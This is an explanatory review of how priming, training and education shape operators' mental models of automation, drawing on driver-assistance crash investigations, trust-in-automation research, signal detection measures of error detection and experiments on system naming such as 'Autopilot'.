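# Priming, training and education as ways to give operators accurate mental models of automation

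## What is a mental model of automation, and why should a better one help?

Automation is a machine or program, including an AI model, that does part of a task a person would otherwise do. In most settings an operator stays in charge of it, such as a driver, a physician who uses diagnostic software, or someone who drafts letters with an AI model. The operator's mental model is their internal picture of what the automation does, how it works and when it fails. Hardly any automation works in every situation, so operators need a mental model to predict when they can leave the task to the machine and when they must step in. One way to help them is to improve that model through what they hear before first use, through training or through general education. Operators who know more about the automation may still not use it better or catch more of its errors.

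A crash in San Antonio, Texas, illustrates the difference. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 at about 75 mph with its partial driving automation (Level 2) switched on. In this mode, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The Ford hit a Honda that was stopped in the same lane, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid it.

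*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the system. Adaptive cruise control regulated the Ford's speed, holding the speed the driver had set and slowing behind slower traffic. Ford designed it so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake road signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped cars, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking in fast traffic. The owner's manual includes a general warning that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system but does not mention the 65 mph rule. The car's separate emergency braking did not act either. Ford told investigators that it would not expect that generation of the technology to recognise a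 stopped car with enough confidence at high speed and at night.

Few owners would guess such a rule. For *Use of Advanced In-Vehicle Technology By Young and Older Early Adopters*, Jenness, Lerner and colleagues (2008) surveyed 370 owners of cars with adaptive cruise control. 43% thought it would work fairly well or perfectly to help them avoid a stopped vehicle in their lane, and 72% knew of no warnings or limitations from the manufacturer. Only about one in six people who received the questionnaire returned it, and the technology was new then, so these percentages may not hold for drivers today.

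The rule also varies from car to car. According to Volvo Cars' *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations*, the company's cruise control stops for a stationary vehicle below 44 mph, ignores one above that speed, and stops behind a vehicle that it has been following to a halt. For some other Volvos, Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* gives a threshold of about 20 mph when the car ahead moves away and leaves a stationary one in front. Above that speed, the cruise control accelerates. A driver who has watched the system stop smoothly behind a queue a hundred times can therefore still infer the wrong rule from what they saw.

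### What the term covers

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished a system from two models of it. Designers and teachers create a conceptual model, which is meant to be accurate, consistent and complete. Users form a mental model as they use the system, and it is usually none of these. (Norman also included the researcher's idea of the user's mental model, which is itself a guess. Measuring mental models is a separate problem.) He watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices, and concluded that their models are incomplete and unstable, that they confuse similar devices, and that they have little ability to "run" a model, meaning to work out in their heads what the device will do next.

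In Norman's view, a mental model has to be functional but need not be technically accurate. The people he watched using calculators pressed the "clear" button several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need it. The habit took almost no effort and worked on every machine, so they did not have to remember which ones needed it. Drivers could adopt a similar rule, such as braking for anything that stands still, whatever the car is doing. But the opposite shortcut, assuming that the car deals with whatever is ahead, also works on nearly every trip and takes less effort.

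Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, defined a mental model as what lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it operates and what it is doing now, and predict what it will do next. They worried that "mental model" might be just a new name for knowledge, in which case research would find only that people have to know something to do their jobs. They conceded that their definition does not remove this problem, but it at least specifies which knowledge counts, and for operators of automation prediction matters most. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues came to a similar view from fieldwork. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* recounts that they first treated a mental model as an understanding of how something works. After studying eight control-panel operators in the petrochemical industry, they added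 how the system fails and what workarounds exist.

Researchers commonly divide mental models into functional and structural ones. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) defines a functional model as an understanding of how to use a system, and a structural model as an understanding of both how to use it and how it works inside. For the Ford, "it keeps its distance from moving traffic, but above 65 mph I have to brake for stopped cars myself" is functional knowledge. A structural model also includes the reason, which is that the sensors cannot reliably tell a distant stopped car from a bridge support, so the software ignores both. Someone who knows this might work out cases that no one has mentioned, such as a van that changes lanes and uncovers a broken-down car. The usual expectation, summarized in UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models*, is that functional models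 serve for everyday use and structural ones for breakdowns, and that people have difficulty acquiring structural models from use alone. This is plausible, but experiments do not always support it.

### Priming, training and education

People can acquire or change a mental model in several ways besides using the system. The main ones differ in when they happen, how specific they are and whether the learner practises.

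| | When it happens | What it concerns | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Before first use | Expectations of one system, set by a name, description, framing or reliability claim | None |
| Training | Before or during use | One system or one task | Often, though instruction alone also counts |
| Education | At any time, often long before use | A whole class of systems | Varies, and seldom on the system the person will later use |

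A name such as "Autopilot" is an example of priming, and a simulator session in which the cruise control drives towards a parked car is an example of training. Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, a government page for the general public, is a brief example of education. It advises that these systems may not respond to stopped vehicles. This advice applies to many makes of car and will probably still apply to the owner's next one, but it doesn't give the speed at which the behaviour changes. Training on one car model can include that speed, but goes out of date when the manufacturer changes it. These categories overlap in practice. For example, onboarding, a short lesson that people receive before they start work with an AI model, often combines a description of the model with practice cases.

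### From a lesson to a caught error

The case for all three rests on a chain of causes:

instruction → mental model → trust → reliance and monitoring → error detection

Suppose a driver learns the 65 mph rule and adds it to her mental model of the system. She still trusts the cruise control to keep its distance from moving traffic, but no longer trusts it to respond to a stationary car. On a fast road she lets the system control her speed but keeps looking well ahead, especially when the vehicle in front changes lanes. She sees the stopped car, notices that her own car is not slowing down, and brakes.

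Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe much the same sequence for cars, with a feedback loop added. Drivers start with a mental model shaped by their disposition, the media and other people, and this model sets their initial trust. Trust affects how far they rely on the system. They then watch what the car does and adjust the model. Instruction therefore competes with experience from the first day, and drivers have many more chances to learn from experience.

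John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the standard account of the middle of the chain. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving a task to the automation or acting on its output. The distinction comes from a theory in social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because circumstances often get in the way. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

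They distinguish the grounds on which trust rests:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. For cruise control, this is the hundred smooth stops.
- Process is how it operates, and whether its methods suit the situation. Here it would be the software's treatment of objects that never move.
- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it within that intention. Ford and Tesla both describe their cruise control as something other than a collision-avoidance system.

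In ordinary driving, drivers mostly see evidence of the automation's performance. Its process and purpose are harder to observe, which is one reason to think that instruction can help.

Lee and See also describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the automation's capability. Trust above that capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so it is low if a system goes from excellent to poor and the operator's trust barely changes. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts one function or mode and not another. With high temporal specificity, the operator's trust changes as the situation changes.

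Specificity seems to me the most important of these for the stopped car, and calibration alone can mislead. If a cruise control handles 999 situations out of 1,000, a driver who trusts it almost completely is well calibrated on average but will still hit the Honda. A reliability figure can correct the driver's general level of trust, but knowing the 65 mph rule allows the driver to lower that trust at the right moment.

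The links may be weaker than the diagram suggests, and Lee and See give some of the reasons. Trust depends partly on reasoning about evidence, but also on rules of thumb about what kind of thing one is dealing with, and on feeling, which in their account influences reasoning more than reasoning influences it. A paragraph in a manual mainly affects the reasoning. People who are disposed to trust automation also do not always monitor it poorly. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Walker and colleagues object that Lee and See's scheme leaves out how much control people believe they have. A driver may look away from the road because she trusts the car or because she trusts herself to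 take over in time, and a lesson about the car's limits addresses only the first reason.

### Names for what goes wrong

Appropriate reliance means relying on automation where it does better than the alternative, and not where it does worse. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that Lee and See draw on, described two kinds of inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, typically by violating an assumption it depends on. For example, when the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Teaching operators about automation's limits may reduce misuse but increase disuse, so an evaluation should measure both.

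Complacency is checking the automation less than its reliability warrants, as when a driver reads the navigation screen while the car steers. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, as when a physician looks only at the parts of a scan that the software has marked. It produces two kinds of error. A physician who overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an omission error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. Rismani and colleagues gave people an AI writing assistant for a cover letter and set it up to make some ungrammatical suggestions. Each one that a participant accepted unchanged was a commission error.

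The terms overlap, and authors do not distinguish them strictly. The NTSB uses "overreliance" for many of the same problems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is a strong claim, and if it is true in general, training could improve operators' mental models and still not prevent the bias.

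### Where the chain can break

Operators may never learn about a system's limitations, or may learn about them and then forget. In January 2018, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged was following another vehicle in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated and struck the truck at 31 mph. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) records that the owner's manual warned about a nearly identical situation. The driver had the manual but had not read it; a salesman had shown him how to use the system. Reading it might not have been enough. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people who were new to adaptive cruise control read the manual's section on it and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after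 the first drive and levelled off by the fifth. Limitations they had read about but never encountered on the road disappeared from their mental models.

A person may still know something but fail to recall it in time. The Culver City driver saw the vehicle ahead change lanes. Even if he had known the manual's warning, he would have had only three to four seconds to connect that movement with what his own car was about to do. Norman found that people are bad at "running" a model in this way. The car's own collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact. The manual's wording might even have misled him, since it stressed speeds over 50 mph and he was doing 21 mph when the lane ahead opened up. His general picture of the system was sound, as he told investigators that the name "Autopilot" was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself.

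In the San Antonio crash, the problem was attention. The road was lit, and the driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at his speed. He was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. Twice in the last 30 seconds, the car sounded a chime and displayed an alert because he had looked away from the road for too long. During the final five seconds he looked ahead for about one second at most, and his last glance lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB found evidence that he understood the system's functions and limitations, and attributed the crash to distraction and overreliance. However, its investigators did not interview him, and because the manual omits the 65 mph rule, he may not have known the limitation that mattered most. But he almost certainly knew that he had to watch the road.

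Such lapses are worse when people don't expect a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which only 1% of driving scenes contained a hazard. Participants who were shown brief views of the scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A driver who has learned that her car will not brake for a stationary vehicle may still miss one on a highway at night, because stationary vehicles are rare there and she does not expect one.

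Finally, the operator may remember, think of it in time and be looking, but still be unable to do the task unaided. To notice that cruise control is failing to slow for a stopped car, a driver must first see that the car is stopped. This is difficult from a distance at night because the main cue, the growth of the car's image, comes late. The manoeuvre to avoid the car can also go wrong. In a similar crash in Philadelphia, eight days after the one in San Antonio, the driver ahead of the Ford swerved around two stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Similarly, a writer who does not know the grammar will not catch an AI model's grammatical errors, however well he understands the model.

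Practice at the task may therefore matter as much as knowledge of the machine. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens (1982), who trained one group to control a system by hand and another to monitor it under automatic control. When both groups then monitored the automation, the manually trained group did clearly better, even though they no longer had the feel of the control stick as a cue. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models. Rouse and Morris were more cautious about such inferences because what people perceive and how they respond also affect their performance, so a better score is at best indirect evidence about their mental models.

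## How can researchers tell better understanding from greater caution?

Suppose two drivers take a lesson on the Ford's cruise control, then meet a stopped car at 70 mph in a simulator, and both brake in time. One has learned that the system ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph, while the other has learned only that it is dangerous. The second driver would also have braked for a slow lorry, which the cruise control handles without help. If the session contains only stopped cars, both drivers get the same score. To tell them apart, the researcher has to include the lorry and choose a measure on which the two can differ.

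### What the common measures miss

Knowledge questionnaires are the cheapest option. Researchers typically list statements about a system, such as "it reacts to stationary vehicles", and ask people how far they agree. This measures what people recognise at a desk when prompted, but drivers like the one in Culver City get no such prompt on the road. Questionnaires can also reward caution. If most items describe limitations, someone who believes the system fails at everything gets nearly full marks, so the list needs just as many statements about what the system does well.

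Researchers can learn more about people's mental models by asking them to explain their decisions. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023), 45 drivers decided in a simulator whether to switch on an automated driving system, and gave their reasons after each drive. On a road with potholes, where the system was unreliable, 29 of them switched it on. Eight of the 29 mentioned the bad surface and thought the automation would cope, so their mental models were wrong. The other 21 never mentioned it. They may have missed the potholes, in which case their mental models may have been fine, or they may have seen them and thought them harmless. Their answers don't show which, and Merriman and colleagues recommend eye-tracking in future experiments.

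Researchers can also ask people to predict what the automation will do, or when it will fail. But a prediction task forces people to think about the machine, and at work they may not bother. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Each judgement was explained with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When people had to predict the AI's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either explanation. In a second experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's help, and the two explanations had different effects, which the prediction task had not shown. When the AI was wrong, people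 still answered correctly 63% of the time if they saw similar meals, but only 48% if they saw ingredients.

In the second experiment, people trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), although they caught fewer of its errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people think aloud during the task. Their preferences resembled those of the people in the prediction experiment, perhaps because they paid more attention to the explanations when talking about them. Asking people for reasons during a task may therefore change what they do.

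Training can lower users' trust in an aid and also make that trust less accurate. If an aid is right 80% of the time and a user's estimate drops from 95% to 60%, she has gone from overtrust to distrust, and her error has grown from 15 to 20 percentage points. Even an estimate of exactly 80% would be right only on average. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who received AI advice, and warn that users can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

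Eye-trackers and mouse logs record what people check. One such measure is the automation verification score, the share of the relevant readings that an operator looks up before accepting a diagnosis. A high score doesn't show that the operator understood the readings, and a nervous operator will also check more. In the experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), a fifth of the participants who followed a false diagnosis, only three or four people, had first called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. From the logs alone, they would have seemed perfectly careful.

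Driving researchers often measure takeover time, the interval between an alert or a failure and the moment the driver takes back control. A tense driver with her hands on the wheel will take over quickly whether or not she understands the system. If the car sounds an alert, her takeover time mostly reflects how she responds to alerts. Without an alert, the harder part is noticing the failure, and the average takeover time excludes drivers who never took over.

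### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate what the two drivers learned. Psychologists use it for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who look for errors in the outputs of AI. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of right outputs that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. (Some authors count a caught error as the hit. Sensitivity comes out the same, but the sign of the response bias flips.)

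The next step converts each rate to a z-score, its position on a normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones. It is zero for a user who accepts both at the same rate. Response bias, c, measures how readily a user accepts outputs, whatever their quality. It is negative for a user who tends to accept and positive for one who tends to reject.

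A hypothetical aid gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A user's decision is sound if they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Sound decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 16 | 80 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Merely warier | 57 | 8 | 69 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Better mental model | 76 | 8 | 88 | 1.9 | −0.7 |

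Both trained users caught 12 errors, while the untrained user caught four. But the warier user also rejected 19 more right answers, and she was no better than before at telling which answers were wrong. A researcher who counted only caught errors would wrongly conclude that the two lessons worked equally well.

Whether her caution is a mistake depends on the stakes. Counting sound decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (19 divided by 8), her decisions are better overall than they were before training. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on the harms and benefits of each outcome. Under this rule, over-reliance means using a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", and reflexive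 suspicion means using one that is too strict. A change in response bias can therefore be worth having, for instance where a missed tumour is far worse than a second look, but it is poor evidence of a better mental model, since a one-line warning might have produced it.

Greater caution can make decisions worse. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin lesions, deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI contradicted people's own answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a clear bias against the advice, although the AI was right in 77% of cases. A lesson that made these people warier would have led them to accept fewer of the AI's errors but probably made their decisions worse overall.

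In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found hints that some ways of presenting AI advice make people warier without helping them tell good advice from bad. They gave 400 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and photographs of jars of beans to estimate. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. Good and bad advice appeared equally often. On the LSAT questions, people resisted bad advice more often when the researchers highlighted the model's uncertain words or left its final answer for them to work out. They also followed good advice somewhat less often, though that drop was too small to be statistically reliable. A plain disclaimer under each answer did better on the LSAT questions, where people resisted more of the bad advice and followed more of the good, but it did not do better on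 the jars.

Their summary measure divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. In the invented example, this ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.8 for the user who only became more cautious, even though that user's d′ hardly changed. A ratio like this partly reflects caution, so it is safer to look at both rates.

### When joint accuracy hides what people have learned

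Joint accuracy is the share of cases that the person and the machine together get right. Employers often care about this measure, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report the accuracy of people's final decisions. But joint accuracy depends on more than judging correctly whether to accept the machine's answer, because a user who rejects a wrong answer must also find the right one.

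Suppose the aid's 100 answers are to four-option questions on a subject the user knows nothing about, so whenever she rejects an answer, she picks one of the other three at random. The user with the better mental model keeps 76 right answers and corrects four of the 12 errors she catches, which gives her 80, the same score as the aid alone. Before training she would have scored about 77. She now catches three times as many errors, but her joint accuracy has barely risen and she appears to add nothing. At work she might look the answer up or ask a colleague, but the test doesn't allow it. For this reason, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether people could anticipate a language model's errors. The meals experiment is a reason to measure joint accuracy as well, since people who can predict errors when asked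 may still not look for them. A study that reports both measures can show whether people failed to learn when the aid errs or learned it but didn't use it.

Joint accuracy is also uninformative when the machine is far better than the person. One of the datasets in Berger and colleagues comes from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, close to chance. Anyone who accepted nearly all of the AI's answers would therefore do well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the experiment and found that even an ideal decision-maker would gain very little from the human answers, so a good mental model of the AI could hardly have improved joint accuracy.

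Guo and colleagues propose splitting lost performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting an AI's recommendations too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from accepting them in the wrong cases. They separate the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of recommendations but picks the best cases for doing so. They applied this method to an experiment with LSAT questions in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Participants did accept recommendations too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from accepting in the wrong cases. If that is typical, a lesson that only lowers people's trust addresses the smaller source of loss.

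### What a study of training needs

A study needs both trials where the automation is right and trials where it fails. Otherwise, participants could score perfectly by always accepting its output or always rejecting it. The most useful trials resemble a failure described in the lesson but involve a situation the automation can handle, because they show whether people apply what they learned too widely.

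Researchers also need enough trials of each type. If the automation fails only three times, one lucky catch changes the hit rate by 33 percentage points. Rates of 0 or 100% are then common, and their z-scores are infinite. The usual correction adds a half to the count and one to the number of trials, so that three out of three becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 88%. Researchers can then calculate d′, but the estimate is still imprecise. Merriman and colleagues' drivers met two safe and three unsafe roads, which is enough to compare hits and false alarms between groups but not to estimate d′ for each driver.

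Knowing what people would have done without the automation helps researchers tell better understanding from greater caution. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when someone's first answer already matched the advice, because that person may have known the answer. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore collect an unaided answer first. This procedure is impractical in a moving car, and it can also improve the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people who have committed to an answer may examine the advice more closely than people who see it straight away.

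An untrained comparison group matters because people improve even without training. They practice the task, see the automation fail, and in a before-and-after test may answer the same questions twice. They also work out what the experiment is about and start looking for errors. Without a comparison group, researchers would credit the lesson with all of this improvement. A stronger design adds a third group that is told only that the system sometimes makes mistakes. If the trained group has a higher d′ than the warned group, the content of the lesson probably helped, beyond the effect of a warning alone.

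A realistic failure rate is the hardest condition to meet, because researchers would need thousands of trials to observe a handful of failures. Most researchers therefore make the automation fail more often than it would in real use. Bo and colleagues' participants, for example, got bad advice half of the time, whereas a good cruise control might fail once in a thousand situations. People who have just seen an error expect another, and they easily miss rare problems, like the hazards in the road-scene experiment. They therefore probably catch a larger share of the automation's errors in the laboratory than they would at work.

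## What do names, descriptions and reliability claims do before first use?

Before people first use a machine, they have usually heard its name, seen an advertisement or talked to someone who sells it. All of this is priming. Social psychologists instead use the word for cues that people do not notice, such as words flashed too briefly to read, or do not connect with what they do next. In one experiment, students who had rearranged sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Other researchers failed to reproduce that result and some others like it. Those failures have little bearing on automation, where the prime is an open claim that people can believe or doubt.

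An open claim can change an operator's response bias, her sensitivity, or both. If a salesman tells the owner of a Ford like the one in San Antonio that its cruise control is "only an assistant", her response bias may shift, making her warier on every road. Learning that the system ignores stationary vehicles at highway speeds can instead improve her sensitivity, because she can be warier in the situation that calls for it. A name is too short to include such a rule, so it probably affects mainly overall trust.

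### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports a highway experiment on how much a system's presentation can change what drivers expect of it. The researchers had 90 people who had never used partial automation drive the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. They called its system "DriveAssist" for half the drivers and "AutonoDrive" for the rest. The system was actually Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped highways and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as a camera detects that they are looking ahead. The version in the experiment could not change lanes or swerve around obstacles.

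Participants read a printed guide, watched a video or rode along on a demonstration drive. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed its capabilities and how much work it saves. Neither contained false information or left out anything important for safety. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head and opened a water bottle with both hands. The narrator, energetic elsewhere, read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. The experiment compared two whole styles of presentation, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the name.

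Everyone then answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles with a researcher in the passenger seat, and answered a second questionnaire. All but two of the 90 understood from the start that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 17 questions about how to operate the system and read its displays, the groups differed on only one, about lane markings. But the AutonoDrive drivers were more confident that the car would avoid a collision in each of eight situations, such as a deer walking towards the lane. They were also reliably more confident in seven of 18 other driving situations, including a tollbooth with a 10 mph limit, which the system cannot handle by itself.

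| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the system needs visible lane markings | 96% | 76% |
| Knew, after the drive, that it does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Knew, after the drive, that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, soon after first switching it on | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
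| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

Drivers' answers on the 18 driving situations suggest that the more sober DriveAssist materials made them more doubtful in general, rather than better at telling situations apart. The DriveAssist drivers leaned towards more scepticism than the AutonoDrive drivers in every situation, although some of the differences were too small to be reliable. The answers about where the system detects other vehicles look more like better discrimination. Every driver in both groups knew that it responds to vehicles in front, and the DriveAssist drivers had fewer false beliefs about the sides and rear. But the answer about vehicles in front was so obvious that even a very suspicious driver would have got it right, so general doubt could also explain this result.

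On the road, the AutonoDrive drivers kept their hands and feet off the controls for longer. Super Cruise permits this, so it is a sign of confidence and not in itself misuse. The end of the mapped highway provided a better test, because the system beeped, flashed a red light and immediately handed back control. Of the AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, against 6% of the DriveAssist drivers. However, few responses were slow, and the difference was not statistically reliable when Singer and Jenness used a four-second cut-off. They also excluded 14 people who already had their hands on the wheel or were not using the system. A cautious introduction may have influenced those people most, so excluding them could hide part of its effect. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take over, which nobody does on an ordinary trip.

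People who had ridden along on the demonstration drives found the lesson more useful for learning how to switch the system on than people who had watched the video did. But they were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds, and only 70% of them knew that the system steers only on limited-access highways, compared with 97% of the others. They had just watched a researcher let go of the wheel at highway speed without anything going wrong, which may have impressed them more than his spoken warnings afterwards.

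An uneventful drive had a similar effect on the drivers themselves. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62% thought so, although the system does not do this.

*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same question and may draw on the same drivers, so it cannot safely be counted as a second confirmation. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites the Singer article as evidence that emphasizing capabilities leads to overconfidence even when the information is accurate.

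### From expectations to crashes

Introductory information can also change what happens in an emergency. Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), in which 40 people received information meant either to promote or to lower their trust. The simulated car had conditional automation (Level 3), which allows the driver to look away until the car asks for help, and participants had another task to do during the 17-minute drive. The trust-promoted group looked less at the road and more at the task. They also took over about 1.2 seconds later on average than the trust-lowered group when they had to avoid an obstacle. Six people in the trust-promoted group hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, a split this one-sided would happen by chance about once in 50 times.

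In this experiment, the prime affected each step the researchers measured, from trust to gaze to collisions. But the drivers who avoided the obstacle may not have understood the car any better, because watching the road helps in any emergency, whatever the driver believes about the car's weak points. Two other situations on the drive did not require a takeover and could have shown whether the trust-lowered group also intervened needlessly, but published accounts conflict about which group intervened more often. The experiment also had no group with a neutral introduction, so it is unclear whether the praise did harm or the warning helped.

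Specific descriptions can change what people believe a system can do, as well as how they feel about it. In another simulator experiment that Singer and Jenness summarize, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: an accurate one, one that left out potential problems, or one that added problems the system did not have. The groups formed very different beliefs about what the system could do. People who had read about the invented problems trusted it less than the others at first, but after three drives, those who had not been told about the real problems trusted it least. Readers evidently took in the details whether or not they were true, so a description can improve discrimination only if its details are right.

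Car buyers cannot count on salespeople to describe these systems accurately. Abraham and colleagues (2017) interviewed salespeople for six car brands around Boston without revealing the purpose, and many gave inadequate or inaccurate descriptions of safety-critical systems.

### The dispute over "Autopilot"

Surveys come closer than road experiments to isolating the effect of a name. Singer and Jenness cite two. Nees (2018) found that consumers associate "Autopilot" with a higher level of automation than other brand names for partial driving automation. Teoh (2020) found that people are more likely to consider it safe to do other things at the wheel if the system is called "Autopilot". But people surveyed about an unfamiliar system have little information besides its name, so these results probably overstate how much the name affects an owner after a month of driving. The driver in the Culver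 City crash thought the name was inaccurate, and he still did not intervene when his Tesla accelerated towards the fire truck.

Names that don't suggest a car can drive itself can still confuse drivers, because they vary between carmakers. Zhang and colleagues compared owner's manuals from 12 carmakers and found adaptive cruise control under names such as "Dynamic Radar Cruise Control", "Smart Cruise Control" and "Distronic Plus". A driver who has learned the limits of one may not realise that they probably apply to the others too.

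California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The case concerned advertising from May 2021 onwards, which also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

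Tesla complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so kept its licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) adds that in January Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which steered owners towards the "Full Self-Driving" subscription at $99 a month. Oddly, the remaining name implies more automation than "Autopilot", which could at least be taken to mean an aircraft's autopilot, which pilots supervise, although the word in brackets qualifies the claim. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has also sued to overturn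 the ruling.

European regulators have pushed Tesla further. *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company began to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while it sought approval in more countries. Germany had called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). The American website kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

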